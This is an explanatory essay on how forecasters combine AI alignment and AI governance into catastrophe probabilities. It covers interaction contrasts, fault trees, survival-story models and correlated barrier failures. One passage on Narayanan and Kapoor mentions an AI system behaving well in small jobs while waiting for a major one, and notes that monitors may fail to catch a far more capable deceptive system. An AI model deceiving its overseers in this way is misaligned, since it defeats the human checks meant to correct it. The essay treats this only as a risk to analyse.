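# Do forecasters treat AI alignment and AI governance as substitutes or complements?

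## The question and the two groups of forecasters

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. AI governance is work on the laws, company policies and treaties that shape which systems people build and how they use them. Anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe needs a view of both, because the danger depends on how the systems behave and on how companies and states handle them.

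Forecasters then have to combine their views on alignment and governance into one probability of catastrophe, and they seldom explain how they do it. Good alignment might make good governance less important, or more important. Economists call the two goods substitutes in the first case and complements in the second. Tea and coffee are substitutes because someone who already has a cup of one gets less out of the other. A left shoe and a right shoe are complements because each is worth little without the other. Alignment and governance are substitutes if having one reduces how much the other lowers the probability of catastrophe, and complements if it increases that amount.

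The answer affects how a good deal of money should be spent. If either alignment or governance is enough on its own, a funder can put the whole budget into whichever is cheaper to secure. If a safe future requires both, doing so may achieve nothing. A method for aligning AI systems prevents little harm if companies in a race skip it to save time, and a strict regulator can only delay development while nobody knows how to build a system worth approving.

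### Terms

Adequate alignment means that the most capable AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and so do not seek power against human wishes. It does not require those intentions to be good, so an adequately aligned system controlled by a would-be dictator would do what the dictator wants.

Adequate governance means that companies, states and international bodies notice the danger and act on it well enough to change what developers build and deploy, so an unenforced statute does not count. A regulator could achieve adequate governance by keeping a dangerous system switched off, even if nobody has yet learned to align that system.

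Both definitions deliberately leave out survival. If "adequate governance" meant "governance good enough to prevent a catastrophe", the risk under adequate governance would be zero by definition, and forecasters would have nothing to estimate.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on a study that the Forecasting Research Institute, which measures and compares predictions, ran in April and May 2023. It defines existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and lasts at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars (roughly a hundredth of the 2022 level) or a population below one million. This excludes a war that kills half of humanity if the survivors rebuild, and permanent rule by AI systems if billions of people live on in a working economy. Other forecasters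 estimate the probability of different outcomes, such as an AI "takeover" or an event that kills a tenth of the population.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. If a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% given adequate governance, she expects catastrophe in about one in twenty of the futures where governance is adequate, weighting each future by how likely she thinks it is. She may still think adequate governance is very unlikely.

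### The two-by-two table

Alignment and governance can each be adequate or inadequate, which makes four combinations. A forecaster can estimate the probability of catastrophe under each. The figures in this table are invented.

| Probability of catastrophe (invented) | Governance adequate | Governance inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment adequate | 4% | 10% |
| Alignment inadequate | 16% | 50% |

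In the top left cell, the systems do what their developers intend and institutions respond well, but this imaginary forecaster still sees a 4% chance of catastrophe, perhaps from a mistake that nobody foresaw. In the top right, the systems are obedient but nobody restrains the people who own them, and she says 10%. In the bottom left, nobody has solved alignment, but institutions know this and act on it, for instance by keeping the most capable systems out of use, and she says 16%. In the bottom right, alignment and governance have both failed, and she says 50%.

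The differences between the cells show how she combines the factors. Where governance is inadequate, adequate alignment takes the risk from 50% down to 10%, a fall of 40 percentage points. Where governance is already adequate, the same improvement takes it from 16% to 4%, a fall of 12 points. Alignment is worth less to her once governance is in place, so she treats the two as substitutes, though not to the point where either one removes the danger. (The interaction contrast, a single figure computed from the four cells, measures how strong the effect is and which way it runs.)

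To get from the table to a headline figure she also needs the probability of each combination. Her overall risk is a weighted average:

overall risk = the sum, over the four combinations, of (probability of the combination × probability of catastrophe in that combination)

If she considers all four combinations equally likely, the result is (4 + 10 + 16 + 50) / 4 = 20%. If she puts 70% on the bottom right corner and 10% on each of the others, the result is 38%. The second result is higher only because she is more pessimistic about whether alignment and governance will happen, since her view of what they can do is the same in both calculations.

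### Skeptics and concerned experts

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people who already disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, such as whether a government will fall within the year. The eleven people in the concerned group were all experts in relevant fields. The researchers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and through the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Worry about AI is common in that movement.

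By the end of the study, the median skeptic put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. The median concerned participant put it at 20%, about 170 times as high.

The researchers picked these people because they disagreed, so the two medians do not estimate what experts or superforecasters in general believe. But AI experts do seem to be split in a similar way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth, cites Field (2025), which found two polarized camps of experts. One camp regards AI as a controllable tool and gives low probabilities of doom, while the other regards it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones.

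Track records do not show which group deserves more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. That is a reason not to discard either group's median, although skill at forecasting a few years ahead may carry over poorly to the year 2100.

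A group's headline figure does not show whether its members think everything must go right, as one might assume of the concerned, or that any decent effort will do, as one might assume of the skeptics. Take two concerned forecasters who both say 20% and both find the four combinations equally likely. The first puts the risk at 77% if both factors are inadequate and at 1% in each of the other three combinations. The second puts it at 2% if both are adequate and at 26% in each of the others. Both sets of estimates average 20%. The first forecaster would tell a funder to secure whichever factor is cheaper, because one success removes nearly all the danger. The second would say that securing only one achieves nothing, because the risk stays at 26% unless both are adequate.

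Low estimates are just as ambiguous. One skeptic may put the risk at 0.12% in every cell, because killing every human being is close to impossible whatever engineers and governments do. Another may put the risk at 12% if both factors fail and practically zero otherwise, but give the double failure a probability of only 1%, which also produces an overall estimate of 0.12%. Her estimate depends on her belief that somebody will respond, so convincing evidence that nobody was responding would raise it a hundredfold, while the first skeptic's estimate would stay the same.

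The groups' actual disagreement seems to involve both the weights and the cells. The causes that Rosenberg and colleagues list include how adequately each group expects society to respond, which mainly affects the weights, and whether each group thinks killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI, which affects the cells.

### Four candidate rules

Most views about how alignment and governance combine come close to one of four simple rules. If either is enough, catastrophe becomes likely only when both fail. If both are needed, the risk stays high until both are adequate, so one failure is about as bad as two. If neither is needed, the risk is low whether or not they succeed, because something else, such as the difficulty of wiping out humanity, would prevent catastrophe. Under the fourth rule, the threshold rule, humanity avoids catastrophe only if its technical and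 political efforts, in any proportion, add up to enough for the difficulty of the problem.

These are idealizations, and few people would accept one without exceptions. They are useful because they differ on particular cells, especially the two in which only one factor is adequate.

One weak piece of evidence suggests that the concerned group leans towards the view that both alignment and governance are needed. A reader commenting on the announcement of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study pointed out that the concerned group's summary of its own position began with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right", and that the skeptics left this out of their summary of the concerned position. But the "many things" need not be alignment and governance, and a person can believe that survival takes many successes while also believing that some of them could substitute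 for others.

### What evidence exists

The obvious way to settle the question would be to ask many skeptics and concerned experts for all four probabilities and compare the tables. No published survey appears to have done this with adequate alignment and adequate governance as the two factors. Expert estimates also appear to be missing for another breakdown of AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the probability of AI doom into four components, different from the four cells above. The paper stated in 2025 that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet elicited expert estimates of these components, and it used illustrative values instead.

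So the evidence is mostly indirect, and much of it consists of one-factor conditionals, which are probabilities of catastrophe given the state of one factor, with the other left open. These are informative but don't determine all four probabilities in the table. In the invented table, with the four combinations equally likely, the risk is 10% given adequate governance (the average of 4% and 16%) and 30% given inadequate governance (the average of 10% and 50%). Suppose another forecaster says 1% if both are adequate, 19% if only governance is, and 30% in both cells where governance is inadequate. His figures for governance alone are also 10% and 30%, so asking only about governance would not reveal that the two forecasters disagree. But he thinks alignment reduces the risk by 18 points if governance is adequate and not at all if it is inadequate, so he treats the two as complements.

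Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of AI takeover conditional on governance alone. He puts it at 7% if strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Political will has a very large effect in these estimates, but much of that effect comes from giving people the time and resources to align the systems. His figures therefore include no separate estimate for the case where governance is good but alignment still fails.

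Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused human extinction from between 40 and 50% to between 5 and 8%, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. The drop could mean that he thinks alignment matters little, but it fits at least as well with the view that alignment matters a great deal and existing methods are already close to adequate. We can't place his 5 to 8% in the table without knowing which side of the line he puts today's methods on.

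The largest of these exercises addresses the question less directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey in which experts revise their answers over several rounds), 272 experts judged 24 AI risks. They gave 18 of these risks a probability above 10% of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, and thought that several would stay at 10% or more even after pragmatic interventions. The estimates with interventions are close to forecasts conditional on moderately good governance. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million people is about one in 8,000 of those alive, and losses can exceed $100 billion without any deaths, so someone could agree with every figure in the study and still be skeptical about extinction.

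Forecasters have also worked on narrower parts of the problem. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find events that would shift their estimates of extinction risk, and produced 75 forecasting questions. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, superforecasters estimated probabilities for the successive steps of one long argument for AI catastrophe. Both kinds of answers can show which developments a forecaster considers important, but they show how alignment and governance combine only where a question holds one factor fixed and varies the other.

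Newer surveys of both kinds of forecaster have the same limit. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In that wave, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Respondents can answer both questions without saying how much such a restriction would lower the risk, or whether it would help more if alignment succeeded or if it failed.

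## What each rule predicts for the four cells

For the imaginary forecaster whose four estimates ran from 4% to 50%, adequate alignment was worth 40 percentage points without adequate governance and 12 points with it. The difference, 28 points, is her interaction contrast. It can also come straight from the four cells:

interaction contrast = risk with both inadequate − risk with only governance adequate − risk with only alignment adequate + risk with both adequate

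For her, the contrast is 50 − 16 − 10 + 4 = 28. Starting from governance gives the same number, because adequate governance lowers her risk estimate by 34 points without adequate alignment and by 6 points with it. Each therefore substitutes for the other to the same degree. A positive contrast means the two are substitutes, and a negative one means they are complements. If the contrast is zero, each lowers the risk by the same number of points whether or not the other is adequate.

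Here are three of the four rules as invented tables.

| Rule (invented figures) | Both inadequate | Only governance adequate | Only alignment adequate | Both adequate | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | +20 points |
| Both are needed | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| Neither is needed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |

If either alignment or governance is enough, the first success removes 20 points of risk and the second removes none. The remaining 20% is risk that neither factor reduces. If both are needed, the first success removes no risk and the second removes 20 points. The threshold rule has no row because it can produce either sign, depending on how hard the forecaster expects the problem to be.

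The formula comes from epidemiology. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses it to test whether two harmful exposures, such as smoking and asbestos, do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. Here the exposures correspond to failures of alignment and governance, so a positive contrast means that the failures make each other worse, and therefore that success in one can substitute for success in the other.

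Economists usually measure benefit instead of harm, which reverses the sign of the contrast. Edgeworth brought complementarity into economics in 1881, and Porter and Siggelkow (2008), in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, credit Milgrom and Roberts with the version that researchers now commonly apply to firms. For AI risk, the benefit is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. In the both-are-needed table, this probability is 90% with both alignment and governance and 70% in the other three cells, so alignment adds nothing without governance and 20 points with it. The contrast is +20 points for survival and −20 points for risk, and the factors are complements under either measure.

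Medical trials can measure the risk in all four cells. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* (Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli, 2024) reanalysed seven trials of statins and blood-pressure drugs with 27,020 participants. The risk of a major cardiovascular event was 4.1% with neither treatment, 3.9% with one alone, 3.3% with the other alone, and 2.7% with both. The contrast is −0.4 points, which would make the drugs mild complements, but the uncertainty was wide enough that they could equally be substitutes. Nobody can run trials on AI catastrophe, so a forecaster's contrast there reflects her beliefs, and she may never have calculated it.

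### When every estimate looks low

A skeptic who thinks neither factor is needed can give the same low overall estimate as one who thinks either is enough, so the two are easy to confuse. Their estimates can also match when one factor is assumed to be adequate. Suppose one skeptic says 0.1% in every cell, and another says 20% if both factors are inadequate and 0.1% otherwise. Both would say 0.1% given adequate alignment, and the same given adequate governance.

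The predictions for the two kinds of skeptic differ only in the cell where both alignment and governance are inadequate, where one is 200 times the other. Their contrasts are 0 and 19.9 points. Skeptics have the least reason to think about this cell because they consider it so unlikely. To tell the two kinds apart, an interviewer needs to ask a skeptic to suppose that alignment and governance have both failed, and to stop her from answering that they won't fail.

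### "Either prevents disaster" means "disaster needs both failures"

Engineers have drawn rules like these since the 1960s, when Bell Labs introduced the fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the component failures that could cause it. Gates join the branches. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) defines an AND gate as one that passes a failure upwards only if all of its inputs fail, and an OR gate as one that does so if at least one input fails.

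The word changes when the subject switches from failure to success. Suppose that either adequate alignment or adequate governance prevents disaster. If disaster happens anyway, alignment must have been inadequate, because otherwise it would have prevented the disaster, and governance must have been inadequate for the same reason. "Either success prevents disaster" and "disaster needs both failures" therefore describe the same futures. By the same reasoning, if safety needs both successes, one failure is enough for disaster. In logical notation:

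not (A or G) = (not A) and (not G)

not (A and G) = (not A) or (not G)

Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, call the diagram of successes a success tree and treat it as the logical complement of the fault tree. In one of their examples, a system has two valves side by side. At least one must open in each of two phases, and both must be closed at the end of each phase. If a valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to open and a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing to close, the system fails about 8 times in 10,000, almost always because a valve fails to close. Adding up the ways to succeed gives the same answer but takes more work. The example shows that whether two safeguards are substitutes depends on what they are supposed to prevent, since the valves are substitutes when the system needs one to open but complements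 when it needs both to close.

The switch from AND to OR also explains why people with opposite views of AI risk can sound alike, since both describe a long list of conditions that must all hold. The concerned group says that survival "requires many things to go right", which is an AND gate on the successes, so any one failure can be fatal. A skeptic may say that catastrophe requires many things to go wrong, which is an AND gate on the failures, so any one success can prevent it.

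Published fault trees for AI have not settled whether the gate between alignment and governance is AND or OR. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) sets out how a system far more capable than humans might cause disaster. It labels some gates "AND/OR?" to mark uncertainty about which combination of measures would make such a system's goals safe. That is mostly a question within alignment, so the gate between alignment and governance is a further unknown.

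A gate is all or nothing, but it is compatible with probabilistic forecasts if a forecaster imagines many possible futures, each with its own gate. Epidemiologists apply the same idea to people. *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology* (Howard and Webster, 2012) describes a scheme that sorts individuals by how they would respond to each combination of two exposures. Some would fall ill regardless of exposure, some would never fall ill, and some would fall ill only if exposed to both.

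The either-is-enough table could describe a forecaster who thinks that 20% of futures end in catastrophe regardless, 20% do so only if alignment and governance both fail, and 60% are safe regardless. The both-are-needed table could describe one who thinks that 10% end in catastrophe regardless, 20% do so if either fails, and 70% are safe regardless. On this reading, the interaction contrast is the share of futures in which catastrophe requires both failures, minus the share in which either failure alone is enough.

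This reading assumes that a success never causes a catastrophe that a failure would have avoided. VanderWeele and Knol call the corresponding assumption monotonicity, and find it plausible for smoking, which presumably never protects anyone from lung cancer. It is less plausible for alignment, because a would-be dictator might do more damage with an AI system that obeys him than with one that doesn't work.

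A contrast of zero also needs care. Take a forecaster who says 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%. Perhaps she thinks alignment and governance deal with separate dangers, worth 10 points each. But she would give the same four numbers if 10% of futures needed both failures and another 10% needed only one of either kind, because the two groups cancel. As Howard and Webster note, a contrast other than zero shows that interaction exists, but a contrast of zero does not show that it is absent. (Averaging the first two rows of the table of rules gives these four numbers as well, so a group mean can show no interaction when every member believes in it.)

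### What one-factor questions leave open

Survey questions mostly cover one factor at a time, and even separate questions about both factors may not reveal which rule a forecaster uses. Suppose she thinks alignment and governance each have a 50% chance of being adequate, independently of each other. Under the either-is-enough table, her risk is 30% if alignment is inadequate (the average of 40% and 20%) and 20% if it is adequate. Under the both-are-needed table, her risk is also 30% if alignment is inadequate and 20% if it is adequate (the average of 30% and 10%). The figures for governance are the same, and the overall risk is 25% under both tables.

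| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk given inadequate alignment | 30% | 30% |
| Risk given adequate alignment | 20% | 20% |
| Risk given inadequate governance | 30% | 30% |
| Risk given adequate governance | 20% | 20% |
| Overall risk | 25% | 25% |

So two people could give the same five figures in a survey and still give a funder opposite advice.

VanderWeele and Knol give a decomposition that explains the coincidence. In terms of alignment and governance, and provided the two are independent:

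fall in risk from adequate alignment, with governance left open = fall when governance is adequate + interaction contrast × probability that governance is inadequate

The one-factor answer is 10 points under both rules (0 + 20 × ½ if either factor is enough, 20 − 20 × ½ if both are needed). It mixes the effect of alignment with the interaction, and the two can't be separated from that answer alone.

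Tables between these two extremes also fit. Adding the same amount to the cell where both factors are inadequate and the cell where both are adequate, and subtracting it from each of the two mixed cells, leaves every average unchanged. Starting from 30, 30, 30 and 10, an amount of 10 produces 40, 20, 20 and 20, and an amount of 5 produces 35, 25, 25 and 15. If adequate alignment and adequate governance never raise the risk, those five survey answers allow any contrast from −20 to +20 points, so they don't determine its sign.

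Some one-factor answers are more useful. If a forecaster says 0% given adequate alignment, 0% given adequate governance and 20% given inadequate governance, she must think that all the risk comes from cases where both are inadequate, and that getting either one right is enough to prevent it. One-factor answers are harder to interpret when considerable risk remains after one success. That risk could come from the failure of the other factor, or it could remain even if both were adequate.

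Independence is doubtful as well. Good governance probably makes alignment more likely, by paying for research and allowing time for it. Suppose governance affects the risk only through alignment, so that the risk is 40% with inadequate alignment and 10% with adequate alignment. If both factors are adequate in 40% of futures, both are inadequate in 40%, and each alone is adequate in 10%, the risk is 34% given inadequate governance and 16% given adequate governance. Adequate governance appears to lower the risk by 18 points, although it makes no difference between cells with the same state of alignment.

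Even knowing the risk in all four cells would leave some questions about causes open. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* points out that two yes-or-no factors give at most four numbers, while a general model of how they could cause an outcome has nine parameters. This matters less for funding decisions, because a funder can act on the four risks without knowing how each one arises.

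### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Whether two factors are substitutes can depend on whether their effects are measured as differences or as ratios. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.4% if both alignment and governance are inadequate, 0.1% if only one is adequate, and 0.025% if both are. Adequate alignment lowers her risk by 0.3 percentage points when governance is inadequate, but by only 0.075 points when it is adequate. The interaction contrast is +0.225 points, so the factors are substitutes by this measure. But adequacy in either factor divides her risk by four whether or not the other is adequate, so measured as a ratio, neither factor's effect depends on the other.

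She might hold this view because she sees two steps on the way to catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a serious incident begins and a 2% chance that it then grows until it kills everyone, for a total risk of 0.4%. Adequate alignment cuts the first chance to 5%, and adequate governance cuts the second to 0.5%. Neither changes how well the other works. They substitute for each other in percentage points only because, once one has reduced the risk, less remains for the other to remove.

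As VanderWeele and Knol explain, any two factors that both affect a risk must interact in percentage points, in ratios, or in both. Asking whether alignment and governance interact is therefore a poor question for anyone who believes that both matter, since the answer is always yes on some scale.

Two actions can even be substitutes on one scale and complements on the other. In the lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% for non-smokers with it, 0.95% for smokers without it, and 4.5% for smokers with it. Avoiding asbestos lowers the risk by 3.55 points for smokers and 0.56 points for non-smokers, so avoiding asbestos and avoiding tobacco are substitutes in points. But it divides a smoker's risk by 4.7 and a non-smoker's by 6.1, so they are complements in ratios. Someone who can afford to clear asbestos from only some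 homes would save more lives by starting with smokers' homes, even though the ratio is larger for non-smokers.

Percentage points are the right scale for questions about lives and money. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work in epidemiology favours this scale, partly for public health reasons. In a world of about eight billion people, the skeptic's 0.3 points correspond to 24 million expected deaths, and her 0.075 points to 6 million. A funder who accepts her figures should pay a quarter as much for adequate alignment if they expect governance to succeed as they would if they expected it to fail.

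Ratios are better for finding out how a forecaster thinks. *Annual Research Review*, a review of how neurodevelopmental disorders emerge, recommends the multiplicative scale where causes act at successive stages, as they do in the skeptic's two-step story. But a forecaster whose numbers multiply may not have stages in mind. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism.

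The choice of scale matters most when comparing skeptics with the concerned, because their risks start so far apart. Suppose a concerned forecaster says 80%, 50%, 50% and 20%. In odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) these are 4 to 1, 1 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so each success divides the odds by four. Each success also divides the skeptic's odds by almost exactly four, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when risks are small. On the odds scale, then, the two forecasters combine alignment and governance in almost the same way. In percentage points, however, the interaction contrast is +0.225 for the skeptic and zero for the concerned forecaster. In ratios, the skeptic's factors don't interact, while the concerned forecaster's are complements, because adequate alignment divides his risk by 1.6 without adequate governance and by 2.5 with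 it.

A difference in contrast between the two groups could therefore come entirely from how dangerous they think AI is to begin with. Dividing each contrast by the risk when both factors are inadequate puts the groups on a similar range but doesn't solve this problem, since it gives 0.56 for the skeptic and still zero for the concerned forecaster. Nova and colleagues use this measure with the sign reversed. Readers can check every scale if a survey reports all four cells.

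The choice of scale matters less for the purest versions of the rules. The interaction has the same direction in points, ratios and odds if one success makes the other worthless, as in the either-is-enough table, or if one success is worthless without the other, as in the both-are-needed table. VanderWeele and Knol call this a pure interaction, meaning that a factor has an effect in one group and none in another. The direction stays the same because a factor that has no effect on one scale has none on the others.

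## The case that either alignment or governance is enough

People who think that either alignment or governance is enough see them as successive barriers. A catastrophe happens only if every barrier fails, so its probability is the product of their failure probabilities, and a few mediocre barriers can together provide a good defence.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is inadequate and a 20% chance that governance is. Suppose also that ordinary defences, such as secure computer networks and DNA suppliers that screen customers and orders, have a 20% chance of failing to stop whatever gets past both. If the three fail independently, the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. An estimate as low as a skeptic's therefore doesn't require any single barrier to be very reliable.

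In the two-by-two table, this forecaster puts 20% in the cell where both alignment and governance are inadequate and zero in the other three. Halving the failure rate of either alignment or governance halves the total risk.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) build a model of this kind with four layers of safety, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive. In a "technical plateau", the science is too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. The ban is a form of governance, while oversight needs both technical tools and people who act on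 what the tools find. A technical plateau requires neither alignment nor governance.

To get the total, they multiply the failure probabilities in order, each one conditional on the failure of the layers before it:

risk = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given neither plateau) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

Cappelen and colleagues calculate this for five imaginary forecasters. The middle columns give the chance that each layer works if the earlier ones fail.

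| Imaginary forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's failure probability is nine times the strong optimist's on each layer, and his total is 6,561 times as high. The gap between real skeptics and concerned experts could have a similar origin. Four equally reliable layers give the skeptics' median of 0.12% if each works about 81% of the time, and the concerned group's 20% if each works about 33% of the time. That is a large disagreement about each layer, but much less startling than a 170-fold disagreement about the end of the world. (This is only arithmetic.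 It doesn't show that either group reasons this way.)

Although any one success is enough in their model, Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and think the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would still need to give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the risk at or below 5%.

They are concerned partly because they look thousands of years ahead. They argue that oversight has to work almost perfectly because small risks accumulate. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 7% by 2100 but 63% over a thousand years. They also count a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their totals should be higher than a forecast of extinction by 2100 based on the same beliefs about AI.

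One weakness of the model as evidence for the either-is-enough rule is that each layer is sufficient by definition. Alignment counts as a success only if the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, so no such catastrophe could occur under successful alignment. Adequate alignment is a lower bar, which merely obedient systems would clear. Whether that would be enough is an empirical question that can't be settled by the model's definitions.

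Leonard Dung, one of several philosophers who published replies to the paper, objected that humanity might survive in ways the four stories leave out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that this makes their total an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high.

### Alignment alone, governance alone, or neither

Under the either-is-enough rule, alignment would be enough without governance, and governance would be enough without alignment. Some people accept only one of these claims, and others think neither alignment nor governance is needed.

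The case for alignment alone begins with the claim that AI systems don't have to meet a high standard for humanity to survive. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the systems need not be moral saints and could simply be indifferent to us, like a system that cares only about obscure mathematics, or one that leaves for space and ignores us. Rory Svarc, one of their critics, argues in *Defending Alignment* that even systems whose goals conflict with ours need not destroy us, just as states with conflicting goals usually don't destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states hold back partly because their rivals can hurt them, and humanity may have no way to hurt a far more powerful AI.

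Dung adds the possibility that, if many superhuman systems exist and some are aligned, the aligned ones may restrain the rest. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story and sketch a simple version in which the systems bargain over resources and humanity lives on the share that the aligned ones obtain. Partial success at alignment would then be enough, without a treaty or a regulator. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might be able to kill everyone easily despite the opposition, and the aligned ones might be weaker if making them safe had reduced their capability. Defending alignment as one possible route to survival is also a weaker claim than forecasting that it will succeed or advising governments to leave AI alone.

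The best-known case for relying on institutions is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to keep improving but doubt that it will ever be much more capable than people who use AI tools. They have little confidence in alignment as the main safeguard but a good deal of confidence that society can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

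Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example concerns misuse. A criminal can ask an AI model for a persuasive email, and nothing in the request shows whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. Training the model to refuse such requests would also block honest users. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the email. They expect such "downstream" defences to protect people from misaligned systems too, along with monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and the security principle that a program should have access only to what it needs for its task.

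Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the way organisations adopt technology. A robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them as fast as possible will be withdrawn and fixed long before anyone lets it run a factory. This safeguard could fail if a system behaves well in minor jobs because it is waiting for a major one. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough. Much of this dispute depends on how capable the systems become. Inspectors with good tools can plausibly catch a deceptive system about as capable as they are, but that gives little assurance that they could catch a far more capable one.

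Some of these defences don't count as adequate governance in the sense used here. A spam filter works whether or not anyone has noticed a danger from AI, and it doesn't change what AI developers build. So Narayanan and Kapoor partly hold a different view, that ordinary defences and commercial incentives would provide much of the protection, with regulation covering what they miss.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls nonproliferation (keeping powerful AI in few hands) brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. It prefers to spread defences across society, which is a different kind of governance from the kind a ban requires. The two strategies can also undermine each other. The earlier essay acknowledges that making powerful models widely available may help defenders but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence,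 if one is possible, and that central control might contain a superintelligence but concentrates power. A forecaster who counts both a ban and widespread defences as barriers should therefore check that building one doesn't weaken the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want regulation, although they come close to the view that neither alignment nor governance is needed when they call catastrophic misalignment "speculative". By this they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle the question, much as further observations settled whether an asteroid with an apparent 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 was on course to do so.

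In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the skeptics who doubt that even an advanced AI could kill every human come closer to the view that neither alignment nor governance is needed. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI might gain little from hunting them down. Expecting a technical plateau also puts extinction risk near zero in every cell. But a plateau would rule out many lesser disasters too, while an AI that couldn't reach the last remote villages might still kill billions.

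### When the barriers share a cause

The main objection to multiplying small failure probabilities is that the barriers may fail together. Race pressure is the most likely cause. A company that fears losing to a competitor may cut short its alignment work and also lobby against the regulator who would have made it finish that work. A government in a military race may likewise exempt its own laboratories from the rules.

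Take the three barriers from the start of this section and suppose there is a 25% chance of an intense race. In a race each barrier fails half the time, and without one each fails one time in ten. Each still fails 20% of the time overall (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%), so a forecaster who considers the barriers one by one will notice nothing different. But the chance that all three fail is now

0.25 × 0.5³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 3.2%

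which is four times the 0.8% she gets by assuming independence. The error grows with the number of barriers.

| Number of barriers (invented figures) | Risk if they fail independently | Risk if they share the race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.8% |

With five barriers, a forecaster who assumes independence underestimates the risk by a factor of about 24. A long list of safeguards is therefore less reassuring than it looks, unless the safeguards fail for different reasons. A funder could also try to prevent the race, which would lower the risk with three barriers from 3.2% to 0.1%. Halving the failure rate of one barrier would lower it only to 1.6%.

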